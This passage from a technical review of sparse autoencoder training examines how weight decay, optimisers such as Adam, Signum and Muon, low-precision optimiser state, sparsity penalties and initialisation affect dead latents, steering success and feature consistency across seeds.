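To test whether latents affect the subject model, Jedryszek and Crook added five times a latent's decoder vector to the residual stream while Pythia-70M continued a prompt. The language model GPT-5.1 compared the result with the unsteered text on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as success if the steered text was closer to the latent's description. Every decoder vector had length one, so the intervention was equally strong in both conditions. At k = 40, the success rate rose from 6.3 per cent (57 of 900 scores) to 13.0 per cent (72 of 555).

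Jedryszek and Crook don't explain why the penalised SAEs have 345 fewer scores. The missing cases may be latents that had collapsed and could not receive a description. Counting them as failures gives a penalised rate of 72 out of 900, or 8.0 per cent. That is a lower bound, and the difference from 6.3 per cent could easily be chance. The 13.0 per cent rate is more relevant to someone who steers only with live latents. Someone who picks latents from the whole dictionary would see a rate closer to 8.0 per cent.

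The reported significance test also treats every score as independent. If each latent was scored once on each of the five prompts, the 555 scores come from only 111 latents. In the extreme case where every latent succeeds on either all five prompts or none, the test statistic falls from 17.9 to about 3.6, just below the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

A second claim is that automated interpretability scores predict steering success better under the penalty, based on a rise in correlation from 0.060 to 0.144. Even if all the scores are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.144 also accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation in steering success. The average interpretability score barely changed.

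Jedryszek and Crook first suspected that the penalty made decoder vectors more nearly perpendicular, which would reduce side effects. But at k = 40, the average similarity between live latents' decoder vectors was almost the same with the penalty (0.042) as without it (0.043). At k = 320, the penalty lowered it from 0.035 to 0.028. They attribute the steering gain at k = 40 to pruning, arguing that removing weak or redundant latents reduces interference. But steering adds only one latent's decoder vector to the subject model, so deleting other latents can raise the average success rate only by removing poor candidates from the sample. The remaining latents could also steer better because training gave them better directions.

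Selection of this kind doesn't create more useful latents. If the scored latents were representative, 6.3 per cent of 16,384 would be about 1,000 steerable latents, and 13.0 per cent of about 1,600 would be about 200. The study has no control that steers with random directions, so some of those successes may be noise in the judge's scores. With success rates this low, such a control could change the comparison considerably.

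### The dictionary-size explanation

A smaller dictionary might produce these results without any weight penalty. An SAE with 1,700 latents has to use them for the features that reduce the loss most, which are the common and strong ones, whatever the seed. An SAE with 16,384 latents has room for thousands of rarer features, and each run may learn a different subset of them. The fraction of features shared across seeds should therefore be higher in the smaller SAE, even if weight penalties don't affect which features an SAE learns.

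Jedryszek and Crook themselves ask whether the penalty merely selects a dictionary size, and answer "partially yes". They argue that the surviving latents are more than a few directions of high variance, because they recur across seeds and steer better. But the latents of a small unpenalised SAE could also have both properties. A control with as many latents as survived the penalty, but trained without it, is missing from the paper, though they name it as a natural next step.

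If that SAE also shared about 35 per cent of its latents and steered as well, the L2 penalty would have the same effect as choosing a smaller dictionary, but would take more compute. A clearly lower percentage would mean that the penalty improves the latents it keeps. A second useful test would be to measure the consistency of the 1,700 most active latents in the large unpenalised SAE. If they were as consistent as the latents that survive the penalty, the penalty would have raised the average only by removing less consistent latents.

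On MNIST, the L1 result is evidence against an explanation based on size alone, provided that almost all the latents really were alive. No comparable result exists for Pythia-70M.

The surviving latents probably represent common features. In a TopK SAE with k = 40 and 16,384 latents, the average latent can fire on at most 0.24 per cent of tokens. If only about 1,600 latents survive, that maximum rises to 2.4 per cent. At k = 320, with 1,000 to 1,700 surviving latents, the average could be between 19 and 32 per cent. The true rates are lower if latents with zero activation fill some of the k places. Still, latents that fire on a fifth of all tokens would be hard to describe as rare, specific features.

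Jedryszek and Crook suggest a more favourable reading, based on the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model gives the shortest complete description of the data. On this view, the penalty removes latents that contribute too little to justify the length they add to the description. They see a parallel in work by Martin-Linares and Ling, who repeatedly retrained SAEs and kept only the most influential latents, ending with a core of 197 out of 65,000. But an average over the data gives little weight to a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, however important it is on that token. A penalty that works this way therefore removes latents that someone looking for rare features would want to keep.

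Changes other than a weight penalty can improve stability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that small changes to the architecture and training of TopK SAEs improved stability across runs and lowered reconstruction error.

### How the penalty reached the weights

Jedryszek and Crook include the penalty in the loss, so if they trained with Adam, it would have rescaled the penalty's gradient. They don't name the optimiser or the learning rate, but their results give some indirect evidence.

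Many encoder vectors shrank to a length of zero, and only the penalty pulls a whole vector towards zero. If the learning rate was 0.0003 and training lasted 200,000 steps, then with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, PyTorch's AdamW would have shrunk a silent latent's weights by 0.6 per cent, and plain SGD with the L2 penalty by about 1.2 per cent. Adam with the penalty in the loss could have shrunk them almost to zero within a few hundred steps. The collapse therefore suggests that the loss included an L2 penalty and that an optimiser like Adam rescaled its gradient.

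It also suggests that the code summed the squared weights instead of averaging them. Jedryszek and Crook note that some implementations average, and that this changes the penalty only by a constant factor, which the coefficient can absorb. Under Adam, however, that factor still determines whether the penalty's gradient is large enough for ε to have little effect. The encoder has 8.4 million weights, so at a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, a typical weight of 0.044 has a penalty gradient of about 10⁻⁵ if the code sums and 10⁻¹² if it averages, compared with an ε of 10⁻⁸. With averaging, a silent weight in the example above would have kept more than 80 per cent of its size.

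The decoder vectors are also consistent with a penalty in the loss, combined with code that removes the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder vector. In the penalised SAE at k = 40, the average similarity over all latents was 0.036, about what random directions give. Adam's own weight-decay setting would instead have rotated the decoder vectors of silent latents until each lay along one or a few axes, leaving most pairs of them almost exactly perpendicular. Other explanations are possible, such as an auxiliary loss that kept dead latents moving.

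If the penalty did pass through Adam, only the two largest coefficients in the sweep, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, are well above the ε threshold. Both should then shrink a long-silent latent at almost the same speed. Cross-seed results at 10⁻⁵ would have been a useful test, because if the collapse depends mainly on rescaling, it should be nearly as severe there as at 10⁻⁴.

Adam may not be the only cause, because an L2 penalty also weakens latents for rare features at the minimum of the objective. In the simple model used earlier, with a unit-norm decoder and a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, a latent for a feature of strength 1 loses half its gain if the feature occurs on one input in 10,000. The average latent at k = 40 could fire about 24 times as often, and would then keep 96 per cent of its gain. The objective alone therefore doesn't obviously explain why 90 per cent of the latents were lost, but the strengths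 of real features vary too much for this calculation to rule it out. Repeating the run with AdamW over a range of coefficients would separate the effect of Adam from that of the objective.

### Weight decay and reconstruction loss

*SplInterp* reports a much milder effect of weight decay on SAEs. Its experiments compare two training methods. The first, labelled SGD, is ordinary training with Adam on small batches. The second, PAM-SGD, updates the encoder with Adam while the decoder stays fixed, then calculates the best decoder for the new encoder in one step. This is possible because finding the decoder is a least-squares problem once the activations are fixed.

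For a latent that never fires together with another, and leaving out the offsets, the new decoder vector is

d = (Σ zx + μd_old) / (Σ z² + α + μ)

Here z is the latent's activation on input x, and the sums run over the whole training set. The coefficient α sets the strength of weight decay, which in this method is an L2 penalty, and μ penalises movement away from the old vector d_old. If α = 1 and μ = 0, a latent that fires with strength 1 on 1,000 inputs keeps 99.9 per cent of its decoder's length, while one that fires on 10 inputs keeps 91 per cent. A latent that never fires loses its decoder vector at once. Rare latents still lose more than common ones, but only because of the objective. Adam doesn't rescale the decoder's penalty. Each update also uses all the data, so no latent goes silent between batches, but both problems remain in the encoder.

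On MNIST, a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss of ordinary ReLU SAEs to close to that of PAM-SGD. Larger amounts raised the loss under both methods. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, weight decay had very little effect on the final loss with either ReLU or TopK.

The experiment could hardly detect damage to latents that go hundreds of steps without firing, because these SAEs had few latents that fired so rarely. The Gemma SAEs had 4,096 latents, and the TopK version kept 320 of them on every input, so the average latent fired on 8 per cent of inputs, or about 20 times in a batch of 256. With ReLU, about 2,400 latents were active on each input. The dataset had at most 10,000 activation vectors, and 90 per cent of them were used for training, so a feature that occurs on one input in 10,000 would appear about once in the training set.

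In general, loss is also a poor way to detect lost features. Suppose a feature occurs on one input in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length when it does. Losing it adds 0.001 per cent of the average squared length to the reconstruction error. If the SAE already leaves 20 per cent unexplained, its loss rises by 0.005 per cent. It would take the loss of a thousand such features to raise it by 5 per cent, and a test set of 1,000 vectors would probably contain no example of any given one. *SplInterp*'s result is therefore compatible with Jedryszek and Crook's, whose MNIST runs also showed that a small group of latents can account for most of the reconstruction.

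*SplInterp* does not report the number of dead latents or any measure of consistency across seeds. PAM-SGD clearly reached a lower test loss than ordinary training on MNIST, especially with between 1 and 25 per cent of the training data, and it also did so on Gemma with ReLU. Some of that advantage may come from its separate encoder weights, because the ordinary SAEs had tied weights, meaning that the encoder remained the transpose of the decoder throughout training. With TopK on Gemma, PAM-SGD became unstable at small k and did worse than ordinary training even at k = 320 and 640.

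### SAEs trained with AdamW

Some researchers train SAEs with AdamW without studying weight decay. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used an SAE to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. Each input combined a word's embedding, a vector representing the word in context, with the probabilities the two models gave that word. The SAE had 3,000 latents and used a BatchTopK activation that kept an average of 50 active per input. The paper reports AdamW's learning rate of 0.0001, β₁ and β₂, but not its weight-decay coefficient.

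If the researchers kept PyTorch's default weight decay of 0.01, a silent latent would lose one part in a million of its weights per step, or 3 per cent over 30,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they also reinitialised latents that never activated on held-out data if these made up more than 15 per cent of the total. Under these conditions, weight decay is unlikely to have killed many latents.

The share of dead latents nevertheless varied widely. In a series of runs on 8 million words, Tjuatja and Neubig changed only how much of the input's magnitude came from the two probabilities. Raising that share from 70 to 90 per cent increased the proportion of latents that never activated from 4.5 to 60.5 per cent. They also found that different seeds produced partly different features, and that the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data. AdamW, at whatever decay they used, did not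 make the SAE's features reproducible, but without a run at zero decay we cannot tell whether the decay helped a little.

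## Changing the optimiser or its settings

Anthropic has published two detailed recipes for training SAEs, in its *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 and January 2025. Both use Adam with no weight decay.

| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ and β₂ | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.999 |
| Weight decay | None | None |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Schedule | Linear fall to zero over the last 20% of training | The same |
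| Inputs per batch | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Upper limit on the gradient's length | 1 | 1 |

Neither recipe is evidence that weight decay damages SAEs. Anthropic says both times that it did not test every choice by removing it, and it reports no run with weight decay. It chose the April settings by training loss, keeping a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1 per cent or simplified the recipe at roughly equal loss. Anthropic acknowledged that loss is not the ultimate objective. By the estimate in the previous section, an SAE could lose about 200 features that each occur on one input in 10,000 before its loss rose by 1 per cent.

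Leaving out decoupled decay probably made little difference to silent latents. Over the April recipe's default 200,000 steps, PyTorch's AdamW with its default decay of 0.01 would have shrunk the weights of a latent that never fired by about 9 per cent. The same coefficient used as an L2 penalty inside Adam would have shrunk a weight of 0.05 in such a latent close to zero within a few thousand steps.

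Anthropic's 2023 recipe often produced many dead latents in large SAEs. With the April recipe, fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead at the end of training, on a test of 10 million inputs. The April recipe lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00005, but it also changed many other things, so we can't isolate the learning rate's effect. Anthropic thought the most important change was to stop fixing the length of the decoder vectors and include that length in the sparsity penalty instead.

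### Setting β₁ to zero

In early 2024 Anthropic recommended and then withdrew a change to β₁, the constant that controls Adam's momentum. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February listed the change among several improvements to SAE training, but now carries a note that the team's views on β₁ have changed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for March explained that bug fixes and other changes had lowered the training loss, and that several earlier interventions no longer gave a meaningful further improvement.

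Google DeepMind independently tested the advice by comparing β₁ = 0 with β₁ = 0.99 on activations from three places in a two-layer language model, plotting loss recovered against L0. β₁ = 0 usually gave a better trade-off and never a worse one, so Google DeepMind made it the default, describing the change as sometimes helpful and sometimes neutral. It also reported Anthropic's finding that the choice between 0 and 0.99 no longer mattered in Anthropic's newer setup.

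The β₁ value of 0.99 is odd, because Google DeepMind calls it the default and the usual default is 0.9. It may be a mistake, although it appears several times in the post. If it is correct, the trial provides little evidence about SAEs trained at 0.9. When a latent stops activating after a run of steady gradients, momentum keeps moving its parameters, by a total of about nine times the learning rate when β₁ is 0.9 and about a hundred times when it is 0.99. Momentum could therefore do far more harm in the trial than at the usual setting.

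Another of Google DeepMind's trials suggests that β₁ affects the path of training rather than which solutions are available. An SAE can subtract a shared offset from its input before encoding or absorb it into each latent's offset, and both versions can represent the same functions. At β₁ = 0.99, the version without the subtraction did slightly worse, while at β₁ = 0 the two were roughly equal. Loss recovered and L0 don't show whether the two versions learned different features.

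In the same replication, Google DeepMind used a small amount of weight decay and let each decoder vector have any length up to one, instead of exactly one. The L1 sparsity penalty favours long decoder vectors for useful latents but not for useless ones. With a little decay, the lengths typically split into a group near one and a group of shorter vectors. A latent's group roughly matched how much reconstruction worsened when the researchers removed that latent. Overall performance did not change, so the decay seems to have marked the less useful latents without affecting the quality of the others, at least on measures this coarse.

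### Learning rate and warm-up

A high learning rate can silence a latent in very few steps. The April recipe scales the data so that an activation vector with n entries has an average length of √n. If Adam changes each of a latent's n encoder weights by the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers its response to such an input, the response can fall by as much as ηn. With 512 entries and a learning rate of 0.0012, that is 0.61. A latent whose encoder vector has length 0.1, a typical starting length in the recipe, can have a response of at most about 2.3, so a single step could remove a quarter of it. With a learning rate of 0.00005, a step could remove about 1 per cent.

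A researcher who trained SAEs on a one-layer language model found that, as expected, lower learning rates made latents less likely to die early. But those runs seemed to settle at a higher L0 without recovering more of the model's loss, so he kept a rate of 0.0012. He was unsure of the result because he had stopped the runs early. Most of his runs used 245 million tokens, compared with billions in Anthropic's original work.

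His SAEs also used resampling, which periodically pauses training to give dead latents new weights, chosen to help with inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Random re-initialisation did significantly worse. After each resampling, he cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value and raised it back over 1,000 steps. This warm-up, which he also used at the start of training, noticeably increased loss recovered in SAEs with 131,072 latents. He ranked it third among the ingredients he tried, behind the number of latents and resampling but ahead of the learning rate. He did not measure interpretability.

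### Resetting Adam's running averages

Bricken and colleagues reset Adam's running averages for every weight that resampling changed. Those averages come from the gradients of the old latent, which is unrelated to the new one. Without a reset, m, the average gradient, would push the new weights in the old latent's direction for a few steps. The effect of v, the average squared gradient, would last much longer. If the old latent's gradients were ten times as large as the new one's, Adam would at first divide the new gradients by a number ten times too big. With β₂ = 0.999, the old contribution to √v would take about 4,600 steps to fall to the new level. The new latent would learn slowly during that time, and might look useless for that reason alone.

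This danger is greatest for a latent that fired recently or has been receiving gradients from an auxiliary loss. After 12,500 steps without a gradient, m is effectively zero and √v has shrunk to about 0.2 per cent of its old value, so a reset changes little.

A reset can cause the opposite problem. Adam's correction for averages that start at zero fades as the step count t grows. PyTorch keeps a single count for a whole tensor of weights, and by the time of resampling the correction has practically no effect. If the code sets m and v to zero for one latent in the tensor and leaves t alone, the new zeros go uncorrected. With a steady gradient g, the n-th step after the reset is then

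η(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The first step is 3.2 times the learning rate, and the steps grow to about 6.6 times by the twelfth. Over the first 100 steps, the latent's weights move about 470 times the learning rate, instead of the 100 times they would move with a proper correction. That is more than enough to kill a new latent at a high learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces the twelfth step to about 0.66 of a normal one, which may partly explain why the warm-up after resampling helped. Filling v with the average value for living latents would also avoid the problem.

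### Signum

Signum and Muon are two alternatives to Adam that some researchers have tried because they seem to leave fewer dead latents. Signum keeps one running average and uses only its sign:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

θ ← θ − η sign(m)

Signum moves every weight by exactly one learning rate per step, unless the weight's m is zero. Like Adam's, its updates don't depend on the overall size of the gradient, but it keeps no record of past squared gradients and has no ε.

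When a rare latent stops firing, m shrinks by a constant factor at each step but keeps its sign. In 32-bit arithmetic with β = 0.9, m takes at least several hundred steps to round to zero, and Signum keeps moving the weights at full speed until then. The weights of a latent that fires once in 244 steps would therefore never stop moving. A single activation would move them by 244 times the learning rate before the next one, compared with about 15 times under Adam. This movement could help the latent fire again if the last gradient strengthened it, but would silence it more thoroughly if the last gradient weakened it. Code that takes the sign of each gradient before averaging would behave differently, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero.

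Signum would also be a poor choice for an SAE with an L2 penalty. The penalty's gradient on a silent weight always points the same way, so Signum would move the weight towards zero by the full learning rate at each step, however small the coefficient. Adam does almost the same at large coefficients, but its ε makes the steps smaller at very small ones. Decoupled decay is applied separately from the sign operation, so it would still remove only a small fraction of the weight at each step.

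### Muon

Muon treats a matrix of weights as a whole instead of handling each weight separately. Let G be the gradient for the encoder matrix W, which has one row per latent. In its basic form, Muon first updates a momentum matrix M. It then splits M into perpendicular patterns of change with different strengths, which mathematicians call its singular value decomposition, and gives every pattern the same strength:

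M ← βM + G

M = USVᵀ

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

The diagonal matrix S contains the strengths, and the last line leaves it out. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which takes less computation than the full decomposition. Muon applies only to matrices, so the offsets usually need another optimiser, such as Adam.

Suppose an autoencoder has two latents and its activation vectors have two entries. If the common latent's row of M is (10, 0) and the rare latent's is (0, 0.1), the two patterns have strengths 10 and 0.1. Muon sets both strengths to 1, so both latents move equally far. If the rare latent's row is instead (0.1, 0), both latents belong to the same pattern, and the rare one moves only a hundredth as far as the common one. Muon thus gives a rare latent a larger step when its gradient points in a direction that few other latents' gradients share. Adam would enlarge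 the rare latent's step in both cases.

An SAE usually has many more latents than its activation vectors have entries, so the latents' directions can't all be linearly independent. With 16,384 latents and 512 entries, at most 512 can be. Muon can't revive a latent that has been inactive for a long time, because a row of zeros in the momentum matrix M produces a row of zeros in the update UVᵀ.

Muon might prevent some latents from dying. If the loss pushes thousands of latents down along one shared direction, that push forms a single strong pattern in the gradient, and Muon makes it no stronger than the others. Some evidence suggests that such pushes occur. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, he found that the encoder vectors of almost-silent latents pointed in nearly the same direction. Anthropic later proposed that gradients that reduced these latents' activations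 had turned the vectors in that direction. No one has tested whether Muon would have prevented this.

### Evidence on Muon and Signum

The main claim that these optimisers reduce dead latents comes from a forum comment by a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. The researcher wrote that Muon or Signum had fixed the group's problem with dead latents, and that both seemed to cut training time by about half. The comment doesn't give dead fractions for Adam, learning rates or the number of seeds. The researcher also reported that gradually lowering k during training worked, but this changes the objective rather than the optimiser.

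A later comment in the same discussion reports results for SAEs with several TopK layers, trained with Muon on the small language model TinyStories-8M. The number of dead latents still grew with the number of layers, but lowering the learning rate reduced the dead fraction to around 3 per cent without hurting performance. Muon therefore did not eliminate dead latents by itself, and part of any advantage over Adam may come from differences in learning rate.

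*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon converged up to five times as fast as Adam on activations from the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Muon used a momentum of 0.95 and a constant learning rate of 0.03. The claim is only about speed of convergence, and readers can't check whether the two optimisers were equally well tuned, because the paper doesn't give the Adam settings or show the runs side by side.

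Their autoencoders also differ from ordinary SAEs in that each latent in the simplest version multiplies two weighted sums of the input, with no ReLU or TopK to switch it off. Its weights therefore receive a gradient on almost every input, and it can't die in the way a ReLU latent can. Training also included few examples of rare features. The paper gives a total of about 8 million tokens, although the listed batch size and number of steps imply about 17 million. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only 8 to 17 times.

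Faster training did not make individual latents reproducible. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, while the subspaces captured by autoencoders of similar sparsity agreed by more than 90 per cent. All these runs used Muon, so the experiment can't show whether Adam would have done better or worse.

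### A lower loss with similar features

Plain SGD is the simplest alternative to Adam. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* compared the two in 24 runs, using encoders with 64 units trained on MNIST digits. At the highest learning rate, Adam reached a loss almost 50 per cent lower than SGD's, but a simple classifier trained on the latents did equally well with either optimiser. The paper does not establish what Adam improved.

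The loss function suggests an answer. With dⱼ for the output of unit j, it is

−log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ) − Σⱼ log Var(dⱼ) + ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

The first term rewards the encoder if at least one unit has a low output, which here means a good match. The second rewards outputs that vary, and the third penalises correlations between units. Multiplying all the weights and offsets by a constant c leaves the correlations unchanged. It also hardly changes the first term as long as some units output zero, and in the paper's main comparison about 47 of the 64 did so on an average input. But the second term falls by 128 log c, so the encoder can lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its weights and offsets, without changing what it detects.

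Adam's weights would need to be only about 34 times as large as SGD's to explain the gap between their losses of −1,420 and −967. SGD's results fit this explanation well. The gradient of log Var(dⱼ) shrinks as the weights grow, so under SGD their size should increase roughly with the square root of the learning rate. Raising the learning rate a thousandfold should then lower the loss by about 442, and it fell by 447, from −520 to −967. Adam rescales the shrinking gradient back to a full-sized step, so its weights can grow much faster. The paper doesn't report weight sizes, which would be an easy way to check this explanation.

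Reconstruction fixes the scale of an ordinary SAE's output, so Adam could not lower its loss in this way. The result is a reason for caution when comparing optimisers by loss, but it is weak evidence that Adam and SGD learn the same features in SAEs. The classifier's accuracy also varied little across all settings, from 92.2 to 93.6 per cent, and a similar classifier using raw pixels reaches about 92 per cent.

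### Low-precision optimiser state

Adam stores two running averages for every weight, which together take up twice as much memory as the weights at the same precision. Storing these averages with fewer bits allows a larger SAE on the same hardware. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested eleven combinations of precision on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. The main SAEs had 32,768 latents, a BatchTopK activation with k = 100, and 500 million training tokens.

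The researcher had left tokens at the start of a text out of training, and the settings differed most in reconstruction error on those tokens. The table compares the Gemma SAEs with one trained entirely in 32-bit precision.

| Stored precision | Error relative to full precision |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit running averages | 0.99 |
| 16-bit weights, 16-bit running averages | 1.22 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer running averages | 23.5 |
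| The same, with stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit integer running averages | 24.4 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point running averages | 65.7 |

The first two rows come from single runs and the others from three seeds each. Low-precision weights did no measurable harm, but running averages with 8 bits or fewer did a lot of harm.

Rounding makes the averages fragile. With β₂ = 0.999, each step moves v only a thousandth of the way from the old average to the new squared gradient. Suppose v is 1, the new squared gradient is 2, and the storage format can represent 1.00 and 1.01 but nothing between them. The new value should be 1.001, but it rounds back to 1, and v stays there for as long as the squared gradient is 2. Stochastic rounding would store 1.01 with a probability of one in ten, so the change would be correct on average. Ordinary rounding could also stop v from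 declining while a latent is silent, and Adam would then divide by an outdated number when the latent fired again.

This experiment measures how well an SAE handles large inputs outside its training data, so it doesn't show that low precision loses rare features. chanind-goodfire calls the held-out tokens rare, but every text begins with one. They differ from other tokens in that the SAE never trained on them and their activations are unusually large, about 14 times the ordinary length in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. Another class of held-out tokens, with smaller activations than usual, caused no problems at any precision. chanind-goodfire does not report dead latents.

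Direct tests of the features found much smaller effects. The researcher trained simple classifiers to predict 113 labelled properties of text from a few latents at a time. With 8-bit averages, scores were 0.0027 lower on Gemma and 0.0015 lower on Qwen, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Neither difference was statistically significant. With 4-bit averages, scores were 0.0055 lower on Gemma and 0.0082 lower on Qwen, and both differences were significant. An intervention test on Gemma found no reliable difference at 8 bits, and automated interpretability scores did not differ reliably between any of the settings.

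The classifier test may miss many changes. In another set of twelve SAEs, the number of latents ranged from 32,768 to 524,288 and the amount of training data varied eightfold. Their scores differed by only 0.017, less than the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Since the test couldn't distinguish SAEs of such different sizes, it could also miss the effect of an optimiser setting that alters many individual latents.

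In one SAE design, JumpReLU, storing Adam's averages in low precision clearly changed the SAE's behaviour on ordinary text. JumpReLU SAEs, which Anthropic's January recipe uses, learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. With the same sparsity coefficient and data, L0 was 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit averages, and 86 with 8-bit averages and stochastic rounding. Rounding had almost frozen the thresholds, which moved by 0.08 learning rates per step instead of about 1. In shorter runs, keeping only the thresholds' averages in full precision reduced L0 from 331 to 27, close to the 20 of a full-precision run. This diagnosis comes from one seed. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that L0 can determine whether latents represent single features or mixtures, so how Adam stores its averages could affect the features through L0, even with the same sparsity coefficient.

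## Sparsity penalties, initialisation and input data as causes of dead latents

Most of an SAE's latents can die even without weight decay. Researchers have attributed this to the sparsity penalty, the random initial weights and the geometry of the subject model's activations, and have proposed remedies for each. The success of a remedy doesn't necessarily show why the latents died, because some remedies revive latents regardless of the cause.

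### How an L1 penalty can silence a latent

Most latents in the widest SAEs of Bricken and colleagues were the almost-silent ones mentioned earlier, which had nearly parallel encoder vectors and random-looking decoder vectors. In February 2024, Anthropic proposed that the L1 penalty had killed these latents before they learned a useful direction.

Consider a latent whose decoder vector d still points in a random direction, and let r be the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained. With a unit-norm decoder, activating the latent with strength z changes the loss by

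z² − 2z(d · r) + αz

The slope with respect to z is 2z − 2(d · r) + α. For a random d, the middle term averages about zero, so the slope is positive and training lowers the latent's activation whenever it fires.

Training does this partly by lowering the latent's offset and partly by changing its encoder vector, whose gradient is the slope multiplied by x − b. If an entry of x − b varies in sign across inputs, its effects on the encoder vector largely cancel. But some neurons in the subject model are only weakly active, and their entries of x − b have nearly the same nonzero value on every input. The encoder weights on these entries grow steadily with the opposite sign to the entries, so they act as an extra negative offset. Every latent receives the same nearly constant values, so the encoder vectors of all the failing latents turn in the same direction. Once a latent stops firing altogether,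 it gets no gradient that could make it fire again.

Adam probably strengthens this effect. Under SGD, the weight on an input entry that is always 0.01 changes a hundredth as fast as the weight on an entry that is always 1. Adam rescales the updates so that both weights change at about the same rate. This could help explain why weakly active neurons matter so much, but Anthropic did not compare optimisers.

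Anthropic's evidence comes from the encoder weights. Failing latents have almost all their weight on the weakly active neurons, while working latents have similar weight on those neurons but also high weight on others. This is consistent with the explanation but does not show that a weaker penalty would have prevented the failures.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) tested this more directly in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ReLU SAEs that started with no dead latents on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and varied the L1 coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1. At 0.1, about 80 per cent of the latents died during training. A strong enough L1 penalty can therefore kill most latents by itself, but we can't infer from this how many it kills at ordinary strengths.

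### The tanh penalty

L1 also shrinks the activations of useful latents, and Anthropic tried to avoid this with the penalty

(A/B) tanh(Bz)

Near z = 0 the tanh penalty has slope A, the same as an L1 penalty with coefficient A. At z = 2/B the slope has fallen to 7 per cent of A, so the penalty barely pushes down strongly active latents. It pushes down a latent that barely fires as hard as L1 does, so there is little reason to expect tanh to prevent early deaths. Anthropic does not report the fraction of dead latents for these SAEs.

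The tanh SAEs recovered more of the subject model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired frequently, some on over 10 per cent of inputs. This may have been because strong activations no longer accumulated enough downward gradient. If so, a large enough penalty should have eliminated the frequent latents, but it did not.

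Frequent latents are not always training errors. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a new SAE learned virtually no frequent latents when trained on a model's activations with the subspace of the original frequent latents removed. This suggests that those original latents represented something real in the activations. It is unknown whether this applies to the tanh SAEs.

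Anthropic abandoned the tanh penalty in 2024 but used it again, with JumpReLU, in its January 2025 recipe. The recipe raises the penalty's coefficient steadily from zero throughout training, so latents have time to learn a direction before the penalty becomes strong. In describing the recipe, Anthropic doesn't say whether the interpretability problem returned.

### Deaths without a sparsity penalty

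The slope 2z − 2(d · r) + α is still positive on average when α is zero, because a latent that writes in a random direction adds to the reconstruction error. So latents can die in the same way without L1. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without L1, and up to 90 per cent of the latents died. Their ReLU SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty, generally had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs, but the ReLU training also used resampling or a gradual increase in the penalty.

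In a TopK SAE, competition for the k places can also cause dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. Without an auxiliary loss, 29 per cent of latents never fired on the training data at k = 64, compared with 14 per cent at k = 128 and 4 per cent at k = 256. The objective and the optimiser were otherwise the same, so weaker competition probably explains why fewer latents were dead at higher k.

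Tied initialisation, one of Gao and colleagues' two main remedies, makes the first gradients of a firing latent more helpful, though it doesn't give silent latents a gradient. If the encoder and decoder vectors are parallel and there is no offset, the latent fires only when the input has a positive component along its decoder vector. At the start of training, d · r is then usually positive, so firing reduces the error.

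The auxiliary loss does restore a gradient. At each step, only the 512 dead latents with the largest responses take part. If e is the main SAE's error and ê is their reconstruction of it, the training loss gains the term

(1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Dead latents compete only with each other for these places, and their decoder vectors move towards whatever the live latents have not reconstructed. This adds about 10 per cent to the computation. With either remedy, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. In the SAE with 16 million latents, 7 per cent were dead, but it had not trained to convergence, so longer training might have lowered that figure.

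Tied initialisation changes only the starting weights, so its success suggests that many latents die because their encoder and decoder start out unrelated. The auxiliary loss is less informative about the cause, because it would help almost any latent with a positive response, however it had died.

Ghost gradients, an earlier Anthropic remedy, also train dead latents on the remaining error, but they replace each activation with an exponential function, whose gradient is nonzero even for negative inputs. Anthropic found that a bug had applied them to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. At least part of their benefit therefore did not come from reviving dead latents. They helped a lot on one-layer subject models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones.

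Gao and colleagues also averaged gradients over batches of 131,072 tokens, which made some gradients so small that Adam's ε was no longer negligible, and they lowered ε from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. The smaller ε lets rare latents, whose averaged gradients are small, take larger steps, though this may not have been its purpose. If a latent fires on one token in such a batch after a long silence and contributes a gradient of 0.01, its first step is 19 per cent of the size it would be without ε under the usual setting, and 79 per cent under the smaller one. They do not report how the change affected the fraction of dead latents. They also noticed that lowering the learning rate late in training seemed to reduce the number of dead latents, but call this anecdotal.

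### Starting offsets and a push for silent latents

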